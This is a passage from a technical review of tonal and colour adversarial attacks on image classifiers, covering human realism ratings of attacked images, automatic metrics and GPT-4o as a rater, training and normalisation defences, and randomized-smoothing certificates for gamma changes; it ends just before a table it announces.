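Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test takes a meaningful difference as its null hypothesis. Let D be the average rating of real pictures minus that of altered ones. Fazlija and colleagues ran two one-sided tests with a margin of 0.2 rating points, the tolerance from their definition. The null hypothesis is that D is below −0.2 in the first test and above 0.2 in the second. An attack passes only if both tests reject their null hypothesis at the 5% level.

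Three invented results show how the two approaches can disagree. The standard error is the typical chance variation in the measured difference.

| Measured D | Standard error | Ordinary test | Equivalence within 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | No significant difference | Not shown |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | Significant difference | Shown |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | No significant difference | Shown |

In the first row, the true difference could be zero or well over half a point. In the second, people do rate the altered pictures slightly lower, but by less than the margin. (The actual analysis used a statistical model that also allows for strict and lenient raters and for pictures that look more or less real.)

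The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing the margin on the smallest effect that would matter. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from pain research, where patients mark their pain on a 100-millimetre line. A difference of 9 millimetres counts as meaningful because patients begin to say they feel "slightly better" at that point.

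Fazlija and colleagues instead based their margin on chance variation. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments and recorded how much the average rating of real pictures varied. The widest range was 0.748 to 1.114, around an average of 0.921, so 0.2 covers the deviation in either direction. This measures how much an average rating can vary by chance, but not how large a difference would make a viewer suspicious. Averages from larger groups would have varied less and given a narrower margin, even though viewers' tolerance would be the same.

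### Ratings of the six attacks

The choice of margin did not affect the conclusion, because the smallest gap was more than five times the margin. The success rate in the table is the share of photographs, out of 2,966, on which the attack fooled the network.

| Attack | Type | Success rate | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue-saturation shift | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
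| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

None of the attacks passed the equivalence test. Failing it does not by itself prove a difference, but the p-value of the second test was 1.000 for every attack, so the opposite test, for a gap larger than 0.2, would be highly significant.

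NCF fooled the network most often and received the lowest ratings, while AdvPP fooled it least often and received the highest. Fazlija and colleagues describe NCF's pictures as strongly tinted throughout and cAdv's as having distinct patches of colour. The hue-saturation shift tended to add subtle greyish colouring. It was rated higher than both of these more elaborate colour attacks, even though its colours had earlier been criticised as unnatural. Selection may explain part of its advantage. Participants saw only images that had fooled the network, and this attack succeeded on about 420 photographs, which may have been the ones that needed the least change. NCF's ratings cover many more photographs, including ones on which the other attacks failed.

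The real photographs came from the same collection in every experiment, but their average rating was lower when they appeared among AdvPP or ACA pictures. Participants in those two experiments also took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 in the others. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that these altered pictures were harder to detect, which made people less sure about the real ones too. A picture's rating therefore depends on the other pictures in the study, so it is better to compare attacks by the gap between the real and altered pictures' ratings than by the altered pictures' rating alone.

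Bhattad and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded that people had a hard time telling cAdv pictures from unaltered ones. In their study, workers saw an altered and an unaltered picture together for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. At the setting that SCOOTER later used, they chose the cAdv picture 47.3% of the time. But the study collected at least 6,000 judgements per attack. If these were independent, chance would typically move the result less than one percentage point from 50%, so workers probably noticed some difference.

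The preference for real pictures was still small compared with the 2.59-point gap in SCOOTER. Several differences between the studies could explain this. SCOOTER participants had no time limit and spent about six seconds on each picture. Bhattad and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, which may fail after a milder colour change.

A seventh experiment tested GA-DMI-FSA, an attack that optimises its pictures for transfer and is designed to keep the change small. It fooled the robust network on only 108 photographs, or 3.6%. The altered versions had an average rating of −0.52, compared with 0.49 for real photographs, and the attack also failed the equivalence test.

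### Automatic measures and GPT-4o

Running SCOOTER on one attack costs about £215, so a reliable automatic substitute would be useful. Many of the attack papers rely on automatic measures. *Natural Color Fool*, for example, reports that its altered pictures scored 4.94 for technical quality and 4.36 for aesthetics on NIMA, the network that scores photographs, compared with 5.03 and 4.46 for the originals. Human raters, however, ranked the same attack last.

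Fazlija and colleagues tested two kinds of automatic measure. The first kind compares the altered pictures as a set with the real ones. One such measure, the Fréchet distance, compares the average and spread of features that a neural network extracts from each set. Lower is better, and NCF had the lowest distance, at 147, while AdvPP had the highest, at 1,865. A combined score from eight measures, seven of them of this kind, also ranked NCF first and put AdvPP and ACA last, which is almost the reverse of the human ranking.

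The difference in the number of pictures may explain much of this reversal. The comparison included more than 2,700 successes from NCF but only about 240 from AdvPP, and the Fréchet distance tends to come out too high for small sets. A small set also covers fewer kinds of object than the full collection. Comparing equal numbers of pictures of the same objects would show how much of the disagreement remains.

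The second kind of measure compares each altered picture with its original. Fazlija and colleagues checked 15 such measures against the human ratings by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and around 0 if they are unrelated. TOPIQ, a neural network for judging image quality, matched the human ratings most closely for four of the six attacks.

| Attack | Best measure | Its correlation with people | TOPIQ's correlation with people |
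|---|---|---|---|
| Hue-saturation shift | TOPIQ | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| cAdv | PieAPP | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| NCF | PSNR | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| DiffAttack | TOPIQ | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| AdvPP | TOPIQ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| ACA | TOPIQ | 0.14 | 0.14 |

SSIM had the lowest correlation of all 15 metrics for the hue-saturation shift, at 0.07. Several papers on intensity and colour attacks report SSIM as evidence of quality. This result suggests that SSIM is unreliable for ranking colour changes, though it is weaker evidence about pure brightness changes.

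Noise in the human ratings explains some of these low values. The rated NCF pictures received fewer than two ratings each on average, too few for any measure to match their average ratings closely. But AdvPP pictures received about ten ratings each, and the best correlation for that attack was still only 0.10.

GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images, came closer to the human ratings. Fazlija and colleagues gave it a shortened version of the participants' instructions and asked it to rate each picture separately. It placed 95.8% of real pictures on the "real" side of the scale. It placed between 89% and 95% of the altered pictures from DiffAttack and the three colour attacks on the "modified" side, but only 61.4% of those from ACA and 29.5% of those from AdvPP. Its average rating for AdvPP was +0.50, while the human average was −0.52.

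Rating an attack's pictures with GPT-4o costs at most about $5. Fazlija and colleagues recommend it only as a first check, and the results support this. People will probably notice the changes in pictures that GPT-4o rates low, but they may also notice them in pictures it rates high. Fazlija and colleagues tested no other model, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

### From recolouring to gamma

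None of the six attacks is a pure intensity curve. The three colour attacks can turn grass purple or a grey wall green. Gamma correction cannot do this, although applying a curve to each colour channel changes saturation and can shift hue. The low ratings of the colour attacks therefore do not show that people would reject a moderate gamma change.

The choice of network and photographs may also have made the results worse than usual. In the *Natural Color Fool* experiments, the hue-saturation shift caused error rates of 78% to 93% on four ordinary ImageNet networks, compared with a 14.2% success rate in SCOOTER. The higher figures include some pictures that the networks misclassified before any change, but a robust network and photographs that it classifies with high confidence probably force an attacker to make larger changes. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that cAdv and NCF altered their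 pictures more visibly than the examples in the original papers suggest. They give two possible reasons, the robust network and the selection of the best examples for the original papers.

They also ran the altered pictures through four ordinary networks and found almost no relation between how real a picture looked and how many networks it fooled. They conclude that their ratings do not depend on which network is attacked. The test does not quite establish this, because all the pictures came from attacks on the robust network. Having people rate pictures made by attacking an ordinary network would settle the question.

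The instructions matter even more for gamma. The study appeared on Prolific as "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. Participants learned that any filter, including a conversion to greyscale, counts as a modification, and that real photographs in the set might be unclear or have odd colours from indoor lighting. Someone looking for edits under these rules would probably catch a purple lawn but might accept a brightened photograph as an ordinary exposure. Outside such a study, a viewer might notice the brightening and not care.

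A comparable test of gamma changes could reuse SCOOTER's photographs, software and scale, all of which are public. It would need several additions:

- Pictures from a search over exponents for each photograph, saved as 8-bit files. Separate averages for brightening and darkening would show whether people tolerate one better than the other.
- A control group of photographs with the same exponents that do not fool the network. If they get similar ratings, people are reacting to the edit itself, and not to something particular about the successful pictures.
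- Both an ordinary and a robust network as targets.
- A question about what each picture shows, since strong darkening can hide an object.
- Real photographs that are under- or overexposed, to show how people rate poor exposure when nobody has edited the picture.
- A margin that the researchers fix in advance from the smallest change that makes viewers suspicious.
- A check of each participant's screen. SCOOTER asked people to set the brightness to maximum and switch off filters, but screens also differ in their own tone curves, which would add to the exponent under test.

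Sample size should not be an obstacle. In SCOOTER, ratings from fifty participants gave stable averages, and the seventh experiment used only 108 altered pictures. A gamma search on the same 2,966 photographs would supply enough altered pictures if it fooled the network on 4% of them.

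## Defending by training and by normalising the input

A defender can train a classifier on altered pictures, as Zhao and colleagues did with AdvCF, or cancel the tonal change before classification. Training can cover many kinds of edit at once, but only tests can show how well it works. Normalising the input cancels some tone curves exactly, even if the attacker knows about it, but it discards information the classifier might need.

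### Training on a sequence of edits

In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022), Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues trained networks on pictures that six attacks had altered one after another. They call the method generalized adversarial training (GAT).

| Edit | What the attacker chooses | Allowed range |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | A number to add to every pixel value | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Contrast | A factor for every pixel value | 0.7 to 1.3 |
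| Hue | A shift around the colour wheel | Any |
| Saturation | A factor for the strength of colours | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | An angle | −10° to 10° |
| Norm-bounded noise | A separate change for each pixel value | Up to 8 levels on CIFAR-10, 4 on ImageNet |

Only brightness and contrast are global intensity changes. Together they can turn white into mid-grey, a change of about 128 levels.

The attack optimises one edit at a time. It draws a starting value for the parameter δ at random from the allowed range and then repeats the step

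δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∂L/∂δ)),

where L is the loss and the clipping keeps δ within its range. For an edit with a single parameter, the sign is just +1 or −1, so δ moves up or down by the fixed distance α. For brightness, α is 0.05 in the tests, which use ten steps per edit, so the search can cross the whole range. It can still stop at a small peak, as in a gradient search over gamma. Trying every brightness shift in steps of 0.01 would take only 41 runs of the classifier.

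The order of the edits can affect the result. If the attacker adds 0.2 to a pixel of value 0.9, clipping reduces the sum to 1, and multiplying by 0.7 then gives 0.7. Multiplying before adding gives 0.83. Six edits have 720 possible orders, too many to try for every picture.

Hsiung and colleagues use gradients to learn the order of the six edits. A 6 × 6 table holds a weight for each edit at each position in the sequence, and every row and column adds up to 1. At each position, the attack applies all six edits separately and averages the resulting pictures by these weights. The final picture changes smoothly with the weights, so the attacker can compute how to change them to raise the loss. After each update, the attack rescales the rows and columns to add up to 1 again, and a standard assignment algorithm turns the table into a definite order.

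Attacks on a noise-trained ImageNet network succeeded on 58.2% of pictures when they lowered or raised the contrast before adding noise, compared with 48.8% when they added the noise first. This is probably because an attacker who computes the noise last can adapt it to the altered contrast.

Training from scratch on all six attacks proved unstable, so Hsiung and colleagues started from networks that others had trained on norm-bounded noise. Training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 took about 16 hours on eight graphics processors with the attacks in random order and 28 hours with a learned order. The ImageNet network took about three days on 64 processors.

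### Accuracy with and without an attack

The table compares three ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. The composite network trained with learned orders, and the last three rows use learned orders too.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Training on noise only | Composite training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 87.0% | 82.1% |
| Brightness | 92.1% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Contrast | 93.7% | 79.9% | 79.5% |
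| Hue | 81.8% | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| Noise (four strong attacks) | 0.0% | 49.2% | 41.9% |
| Brightness, contrast and noise | 0.0% | 19.1% | 32.5% |
| All edits except noise | 44.2% | 21.3% | 66.6% |
| All six edits | 0.0% | 3.7% | 21.8% |

Composite training helps against combined attacks. Adding brightness and contrast changes to noise reduces the noise-trained network's accuracy to 19.1%, compared with 32.5% for the composite-trained network. However, the composite-trained network is about five percentage points less accurate than the noise-trained one on clean pictures, and about seven points less accurate under noise alone.

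The ordinary network is the most accurate of the three against brightness or contrast changes alone. Brightness changes fooled it on 3.3% of the pictures it had classified correctly, compared with 11.7% for the noise-trained network and 2.2% for the composite one. For contrast, the rates were 1.6%, 8.4% and 3.3%. On CIFAR-10, composite training mostly repairs a weakness to tonal changes that noise training introduced. A defender who expects only mild brightness and contrast changes would do better with an ordinary network.

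The case for composite training is somewhat stronger on ImageNet, where it cut the success rate of brightness attacks from 9.5% for the ordinary network to 3.9%. But accuracy on clean pictures fell from 76.1% to 60.0%, so the composite network still classified fewer brightness-attacked pictures correctly (57.7%) than the ordinary one (69.2%).

Much of the benefit does not depend on searching for harmful edits. In a control experiment, Hsiung and colleagues applied random edits to the CIFAR-10 training pictures and then ran ordinary noise-based adversarial training on them. They started from a noise-trained network that was 8.1% accurate under the five edits without noise, and this training raised its accuracy to 47.5%. Composite training of the same architecture reached 66.7%. Random edits gave about two-thirds of the improvement, and the network trained on them was also two points more accurate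 on clean pictures.

These accuracies also depend on how well the attack searches for parameters. The five edits fooled the noise-trained ResNet-50 on 75.5% of pictures when Hsiung and colleagues optimised the parameters one after another, and on 46.3% when they optimised them all jointly. A better search might lower the accuracies in the table further.

Hsiung and colleagues also ranked the ten best CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard under their own attack. The rankings correlated only weakly with the leaderboard's, at 0.36 for random orders and 0.38 for learned ones, and they conclude from this that norm-based evaluation is incomplete. The conclusion is sound, but these correlations are weak evidence for it, because the rankings from the two versions of the attack correlated even less with each other (0.16). This suggests that ten closely matched models are hard to rank reliably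 under either version.

### Edits that the training did not include

Hsiung and colleagues tested their networks only on the six kinds of edit used in training, so their results do not show how the networks would handle a gamma curve. The training probably gives some protection, because subtracting 0.125 from every pixel value, which the training range allows, puts every tone within 32 levels of where a gamma exponent of 2 would put it, and that exponent moves some tones by 64 levels. But nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against a search over gamma exponents, or published any test in 2025 or 2026 of whether training on brightness and contrast protects against other tone curves.

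The range of the edits matters as well as their kind. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) draws contrast factors between 0.1 and 1.9 for its tests, a much wider range than the 0.7 to 1.3 used in composite training.

Work on colour attacks gives indirect evidence. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) trains networks on one attack and tests them on others, including ReColor, which is presumably ReColorAdv. The table shows accuracy for networks trained without the paper's added regularisation.

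| Attack used in training | No attack | Noise with a limit on each pixel | ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise with a limit on each pixel | 84.5% | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Noise with a limit on total Euclidean size | 90.0% | 7.6% | 33.9% |
| Spatial distortion | 83.3% | 1.5% | 13.4% |

Training classifiers on noise with a limit on each pixel also defended them well against ReColor, and against ReColorAdv in Laidlaw and Feizi's experiments. This training may be less effective against an unrestricted gamma curve, which lacks ReColorAdv's limit on how far each colour can move.

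In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) found that defending against noise conflicts sharply with defending against the less restricted colour curves of AdvCF, which they call by its earlier name, ACE. On CIFAR-100, a set like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, a network trained on noise alone was 25.5% accurate under noise. RAMP, an earlier method for training against several attacks, was equally accurate under noise but only 2.9% accurate under ACE. MNG, another such method, was 30.3% accurate under ACE but only 4.7% accurate under noise.

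Their explanation is based on the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. To resist noise, a classifier needs this gradient to be small, so that no slight change to the pixels raises the loss much. Resisting colour curves requires the gradient to have no component along the directions in which the curves move the image. These requirements conflict when those directions also help to distinguish the classes.

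A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the useful direction has length 1, with a component of 0.6 along the colour direction and 0.8 at right angles to it. A gradient of length 1 can produce a response of 1 along the useful direction. If the gradient must have no colour component, its length must be 1/0.8 = 1.25 to produce the same response, which makes the network 25% more sensitive to noise measured by Euclidean distance. The argument holds only for small changes, whereas ACE makes large ones. The theorem also does not cover the norm used in the experiment, which limits the largest change to any pixel.

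To ease the conflict, Xie and colleagues train a small classifier to recognise the type of attack from its spatial frequencies and send each picture to a specialised part of the network. This gave 37.4% accuracy under ACE and 13.6% under noise, but the noise figure is still only about half of what training on noise alone achieved. Because the system learns its attack types from known attacks, a new tone curve might lead it to choose the wrong part.

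In face recognition, *StyleAT* (2026) trains on style edits and norm-bounded noise together, because some attacks with visible edits, such as FilterFool, also hide faint noise in the picture. Here, adding the noise did not reduce robustness to the style edits, so whether the two kinds of training conflict seems to depend on the edits and the task.

### Robust accuracy and the tones of a dataset

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, tested how changing the gamma of a whole dataset affects robustness. They applied the same exponent, between 0.6 and 1.4, to every training and test picture in CIFAR-10, then trained and tested new networks on the altered pictures. The only attack was norm-bounded noise.

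Under ordinary training, accuracy hardly changed with the exponent. Under adversarial training with PGD, both clean and robust accuracy varied widely. Ding and colleagues published the gamma results as a graph without printed values, but they give exact figures for another monotone curve, which they call saturation although it changes contrast rather than colour strength:

T(x) = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p).

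At p = 2 the picture stays the same. Larger values of p push tones towards black and white, and smaller ones pull them towards mid-grey. The attack in the table is PGD noise of up to 8 levels.

| p | Value that 0.25 becomes | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 0.25 | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
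| 4 | 0.15 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 0.08 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 0.04 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| Infinite (pure black and white) | 0.00 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Between p = 1 and p = 16, the accuracy of ordinary networks varies by little more than two points, while robust accuracy rises from 33.0% to 79.4%. The objects in the pictures, the training method and the noise limit all stay the same. A robust accuracy of 43% therefore applies to one network on one dataset with one encoding of its tones, and it may not hold for pictures from a camera with a different exposure or tone curve.

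At p = 8, plain PGD training from 2019 scores 78.1%, above the 75.28% that Bunzel reported for the best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard in 2026. Ding and colleagues used a weaker attack than the leaderboard does, but applying a tone curve alone can evidently change the score as much as years of research have.

However, the curve is not a defence. In these experiments, the attacker adds noise after the curve is applied. If a defender applied the curve to incoming images, the attacker could add noise first, and the curve would magnify it. At p = 8, a change of 8 levels from mid-grey becomes a change of 64.

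Ding and colleagues examined two explanations for the change in robustness. The first is that pixels at pure black or white can move in only one direction, which leaves the attacker less room, but letting the noise go beyond black and white made almost no difference. The second is that the curve moves pictures of different classes further apart. Robust accuracy rises with this distance, but distance cannot be the whole explanation, because versions of MNIST with equal distances between classes still differed in robustness.

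*Robust Local Features for Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2019) measured the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks on gamma-altered test pictures. Networks trained with the paper's method had smaller gradients than those trained with two standard methods. Smaller gradients suggest less sensitivity to slight noise, but they do not measure how many pictures an attacker could get misclassified.

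### Cancelling a tone curve before classification

Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks start by standardising each picture. They subtract the picture's own mean m from every pixel value and divide by its standard deviation s:

z = (x − m)/s.

The studies above do not derive the following results about this step and histogram equalisation, but each result takes only a few lines of algebra.

Suppose an attacker changes contrast and brightness, so that x′ = c·x + b with c > 0, and no pixel reaches the limits at 0 and 1. The new mean is c·m + b and the new standard deviation is c·s. Standardising the altered picture gives

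z′ = (c·x + b − c·m − b)/(c·s) = (x − m)/s = z.

The network receives the same input as before, apart from rounding, so no search over b and c can change its prediction. Many classifiers instead subtract a fixed mean and divide by a fixed standard deviation, both computed from the whole training set. This does not cancel the intensity change, because the same two values are used for every image.

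Gamma is not a straight line, so standardisation does not cancel it. Histogram equalisation does. In its simplest form, it replaces each pixel value with the share of the picture's pixels that are at or below that value:

h(xᵢ) = (number of pixels j with xⱼ ≤ xᵢ)/n,

where n is the number of pixels. If T is strictly increasing, T(xⱼ) ≤ T(xᵢ) holds exactly when xⱼ ≤ xᵢ. The count stays the same for every pixel, and so does the equalised picture. (Common software also rescales the result so that the darkest tone becomes black.)

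The table applies both methods to a grey picture with four pixels.

| Change | Pixel values | After standardisation | After histogram equalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
| 0.5·x + 0.2 | 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
| Gamma exponent of 2 | 0.01, 0.09, 0.25, 0.49 | −1.09, −0.65, 0.22, 1.53 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
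| x + 0.6, with clipping | 0.7, 0.9, 1, 1 | −1.63, 0, 0.82, 0.82 | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1 |
| Inversion | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 |

Clipping defeats both methods, because it merges different tones.

Standardisation can cancel a gamma change if the defender first takes the logarithm of each pixel value x. Since ln(k·x^γ) = ln k + γ·ln x, the gamma exponent scales ln x and the contrast factor k shifts it, and standardisation removes both effects. Standardising the logarithms no longer cancels an added brightness shift, and it needs a rule for black pixels because ln 0 is undefined.

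Rounding to 8 bits can cause large errors after equalisation. If 30% of a night photograph's pixels have the twelve darkest levels, which an exponent of 2 turns black, equalisation gives all of them the value 0.3. In the equalised original, they would be spread between 0 and 0.3, so some pixels differ by up to about 76 levels. Equalisation therefore cancels the intensity change well in well-exposed pictures but poorly in dark ones.

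### The price of normalisation

Standardisation removes information about overall brightness and contrast, so the network receives similar inputs for a bright wall and a dim one. Equalisation also removes the size of the differences between tones. It produces the same result for pixel values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as for 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.90, although the second picture is nearly flat apart from one bright spot.

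Equalising the red, green and blue channels of a colour picture separately cancels any strictly increasing curve applied to each channel, including AdvCF's curves before rounding. But it also gives all three channels roughly the same spread of values, so a sunset loses its red cast. This may hurt a classifier that needs colour, for example to distinguish bird species.

Equalising only the lightness keeps more of the colour, but it does not fully cancel even a gamma curve. Equalisation depends on the order of the pixels' lightness values, and a gamma curve applied to each colour channel can change that order. For example, by the usual greyscale formula, a grey of 0.5 is lighter than a green of (0, 0.8, 0), which has a lightness of 0.47. After an exponent of 2, the green is lighter, at 0.38 compared with 0.25 for the grey.

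Both methods amplify noise in low-contrast pictures. Suppose half of a picture's pixels are spread evenly over ten neighbouring levels, as in a photograph of fog. Equalisation stretches those levels over half of the full range, so a change of 8 levels becomes a change of about 102 levels. This helps a norm-bounded attacker and makes camera noise more visible.

The effect of standardisation on a norm-bounded attack can be calculated exactly. If every picture in a dataset is reduced to half its original contrast, a standardising network receives the same clean inputs as before, so its clean accuracy stays the same. But noise of 8 levels now has the same effect as noise of 16 levels had on the original pictures, apart from clipping at black and white, so the network's robust accuracy at 8 levels falls to its former value at 16.

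An attacker can also exploit the normalisation because it depends on the whole picture. A black border that covers a quarter of the area changes the equalised value of each remaining pixel from h to 0.25 + 0.75·h, which raises the brightness and lowers the contrast. Such a border would be obvious, but someone streaming a pirated boxing match could still use it.

Standardisation and histogram equalisation do not correct curves that reverse dark and light. Inversion changes the sign of every standardised value and reverses the order of the equalised ones. ALA can reverse some tones and keep the rest in order, and a defender who does not know which tones were reversed cannot undo the change. Training can cover some of these cases, as it did for Volpi and Murino's MNIST network, which was trained on images with random edits that included partial inversion.

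## Certified robustness to a range of gamma values

Accuracy under attack can overstate a classifier's robustness, because a better search might find more failures. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated range alters the prediction, though the proof may hold only with a stated probability. Muravev and Petiushko produced what they believe are the first certificates for gamma correction.

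### A vote over random exponents

Their method, randomized smoothing, builds a new classifier from an ordinary one, f, by voting. The smoothed classifier makes many random copies of the picture, runs f on each, and returns the most frequent label. In the original version, the copies differ by Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If f gives the leading label with probability at least p_A and any other label with probability at most p_B, the vote's winner stays the same under every additive change of Euclidean size below

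r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. *Position* (2025) still gives this formula as the standard certificate for additive changes.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the method to transformations such as rotation by randomising the angle instead of the pixels. For gamma, the random quantity is an exponent β, and the smoothed classifier is

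g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P(f(x^β) = c).

The proof requires two transformations in a row to equal one transformation of the same kind. Gamma meets this condition because (x^γ)^β = x^(γβ). If the attacker applies an exponent of 1.5 and the defender then draws 0.8, f receives the original picture raised to the power 1.2, which could also have come up in a vote on the original. The attack therefore only changes how often each exponent occurs.

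The random exponents have to be positive and should lie around 1, which leaves the picture unchanged. Muravev and Petiushko draw them from a Rayleigh distribution, a skewed distribution on the positive numbers. They set its scale so that the median is 1, which gave better certificates than a mean of 1. The probability of drawing an exponent of at most z is then

F(z) = 1 − 2^(−z²).

### The certified interval

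Let p be a lower bound on the probability of the leading label, and suppose that all the remaining probability could belong to a single rival. The theorem then guarantees the same prediction for every attack exponent between

γ₁ = √(log₂(1/p)) and γ₂ = √(log₂(1/(1 − p))).

For p = 0.9, these are √0.152 = 0.39 and √3.32 = 1.82. The upper end follows from the worst case for a darkening attack. Since f gives the leading label on 90% of the random copies, it may fail on the other 10%. A darkening attack multiplies every exponent by γ, so it does the most damage if f fails on exactly the largest 10% of the Rayleigh exponents, which lie above 1.82. After the attack, f fails on a copy if βγ is above 1.82, or β above 1.82/γ. It fails on half the copies when 1.82/γ equals the median, 1, so the label is safe for any γ below 1.82. For brightening, the worst classifier fails on the smallest 10% of exponents,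 which lie below 0.39, and the same argument gives the lower end.

A gamma of 0.39 changes some pixels by about 85 of 255 levels, and a gamma of 1.82 changes some by about 55, so the certificate covers much larger pixel changes than the usual norm bounds do. Bounding the runner-up label's probability separately widens the certified range. For example, if the leading label has a probability of at least 0.6, the range is 0.86 to 1.15, but it widens to between 0.71 and 1.33 if no other label has a probability above 0.2.

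The guarantee also applies to a received picture that may already have been altered. Suppose the vote certifies the range from 0.39 to 1.82 around that picture. If an attacker raised the original to the power γ, then the original is the received picture raised to the power 1/γ. The original therefore has the same label if 1/γ lies in the certified range, which means γ is between about 0.55 and 2.6.

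### Certified accuracy

A defender cannot compute the leading label's exact probability, so they estimate it from a sample of copies. A standard binomial bound converts the vote count into a lower bound p, which exceeds the true probability with a chance of at most 0.001. If p is not above one half, the smoothed classifier abstains.

The number of copies limits the certificate even when the vote is unanimous. By the formulas above, 1,000 identical votes give p = 0.993 and a range from 0.100 to 2.68. With 100,000 identical votes, the range extends from 0.010 to 3.72.

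Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and whose certificates cover a given range. On ImageNet, a smoothed ResNet-50 reached 63% for exponents from 0.100 to 2.68. This is the widest range that 1,000 copies can certify, so f must have labelled every copy of those pictures correctly. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 81% for exponents from 0.154 to 2.44, a range that requires at least about 995 correct votes out of 1,000 for each picture.

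### Smoothing over the logarithm

Since ln(γβ) = ln γ + ln β, a defender can also take logarithms and use the standard methods for additive noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on ln β, and with p_B = 1 − p, the label is certified for |ln γ| < σ·Φ⁻¹(p). The certified interval for γ is symmetric in ratio, so it includes 1/2 whenever it includes 2.

The table compares the distributions at the same standard deviation of ln β, 0.64, which is the value for the Rayleigh distribution. The intervals follow from the worst-case argument above.

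| Distribution | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rayleigh on β | 0.86 to 1.15 | 0.39 to 1.82 | 0.12 to 2.58 |
| Gaussian on ln β | 0.85 to 1.18 | 0.44 to 2.27 | 0.22 to 4.45 |
| Laplace on ln β | 0.90 to 1.11 | 0.48 to 2.07 | 0.17 to 5.89 |
| Uniform on ln β | 0.80 to 1.25 | 0.41 to 2.43 | 0.34 to 2.97 |

At high vote shares, Rayleigh smoothing certifies more brightening and less darkening than the other distributions. The table uses the same p for every distribution, but a real classifier may do better on one set of random exponents than on another.

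Muravev and Petiushko tested this by training a separate ResNet-110 for each distribution and certifying 500 CIFAR-10 images, using 100,000 copies of each. Rayleigh smoothing did best for small exponents, which brighten the image, but not for large ones. They also tried the inverse distribution, 1/β, which favours darkening. It improved the certificates for large exponents, but they were still worse than Rayleigh's for the corresponding small exponents.

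*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) certifies robustness differently. It bounds how fast the correct label's vote share can change as the exponent changes, then adds up this bound from 1 to the attacker's exponent. The label is certified if the share cannot have fallen to one half along the way. The method also covers sequences of different transformations, provided they combine by a known rule, as gamma exponents do. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it gave a certified accuracy of 66% for exponents from 1 to 2. That range is much narrower than Muravev and Petiushko's and includes no brightening, so the result isn't clearly better than their 63%. The method also approximates the bounds numerically from random samples, so the guarantee depends on how good the approximation is.

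### Rounding and a second layer of noise

The certificates so far assume that the attacked picture keeps its exact values. Saving it as an 8-bit file rounds those values, which breaks the product rule. Suppose the attacker applies an exponent of 2 and saves the file, and the defender then draws an exponent of 0.5. The exponents would cancel without rounding, but squaring and rounding turns levels 12 to 19 into level 1, which the defender's exponent maps to level 16. The classifier f then receives a picture that could not have come up in the vote on the original, so the proof no longer applies.

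Muravev and Petiushko repair the proof with a method from Fischer and colleagues:

1. Choose a limit E on the rounding error, in Euclidean distance, that covers most cases. The limit of 0.22 mentioned earlier covers 90% for attack exponents from 0.71 to 1.33, and 0.18 is enough for 0.86 to 1.15.
2. Smooth f with additive Gaussian noise, so that its label provably survives any change of size E.
3. Use this smoothed classifier in place of f in the vote over exponents.
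4. Subtract the probability that the earlier steps fail from the leading label's share, and add it to the runner-up's.

In the second step, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, or about 64 levels, and f has to give the same label on at least 81% of the noisy copies to tolerate an error of 0.22. Every random exponent also needs its own set of noisy copies, so keeping 1,000 exponents with 50 copies each would take 50,000 runs of f per picture. To save computation, Muravev and Petiushko used only 20 or 40 exponents. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, where the error probability applies to each vote.

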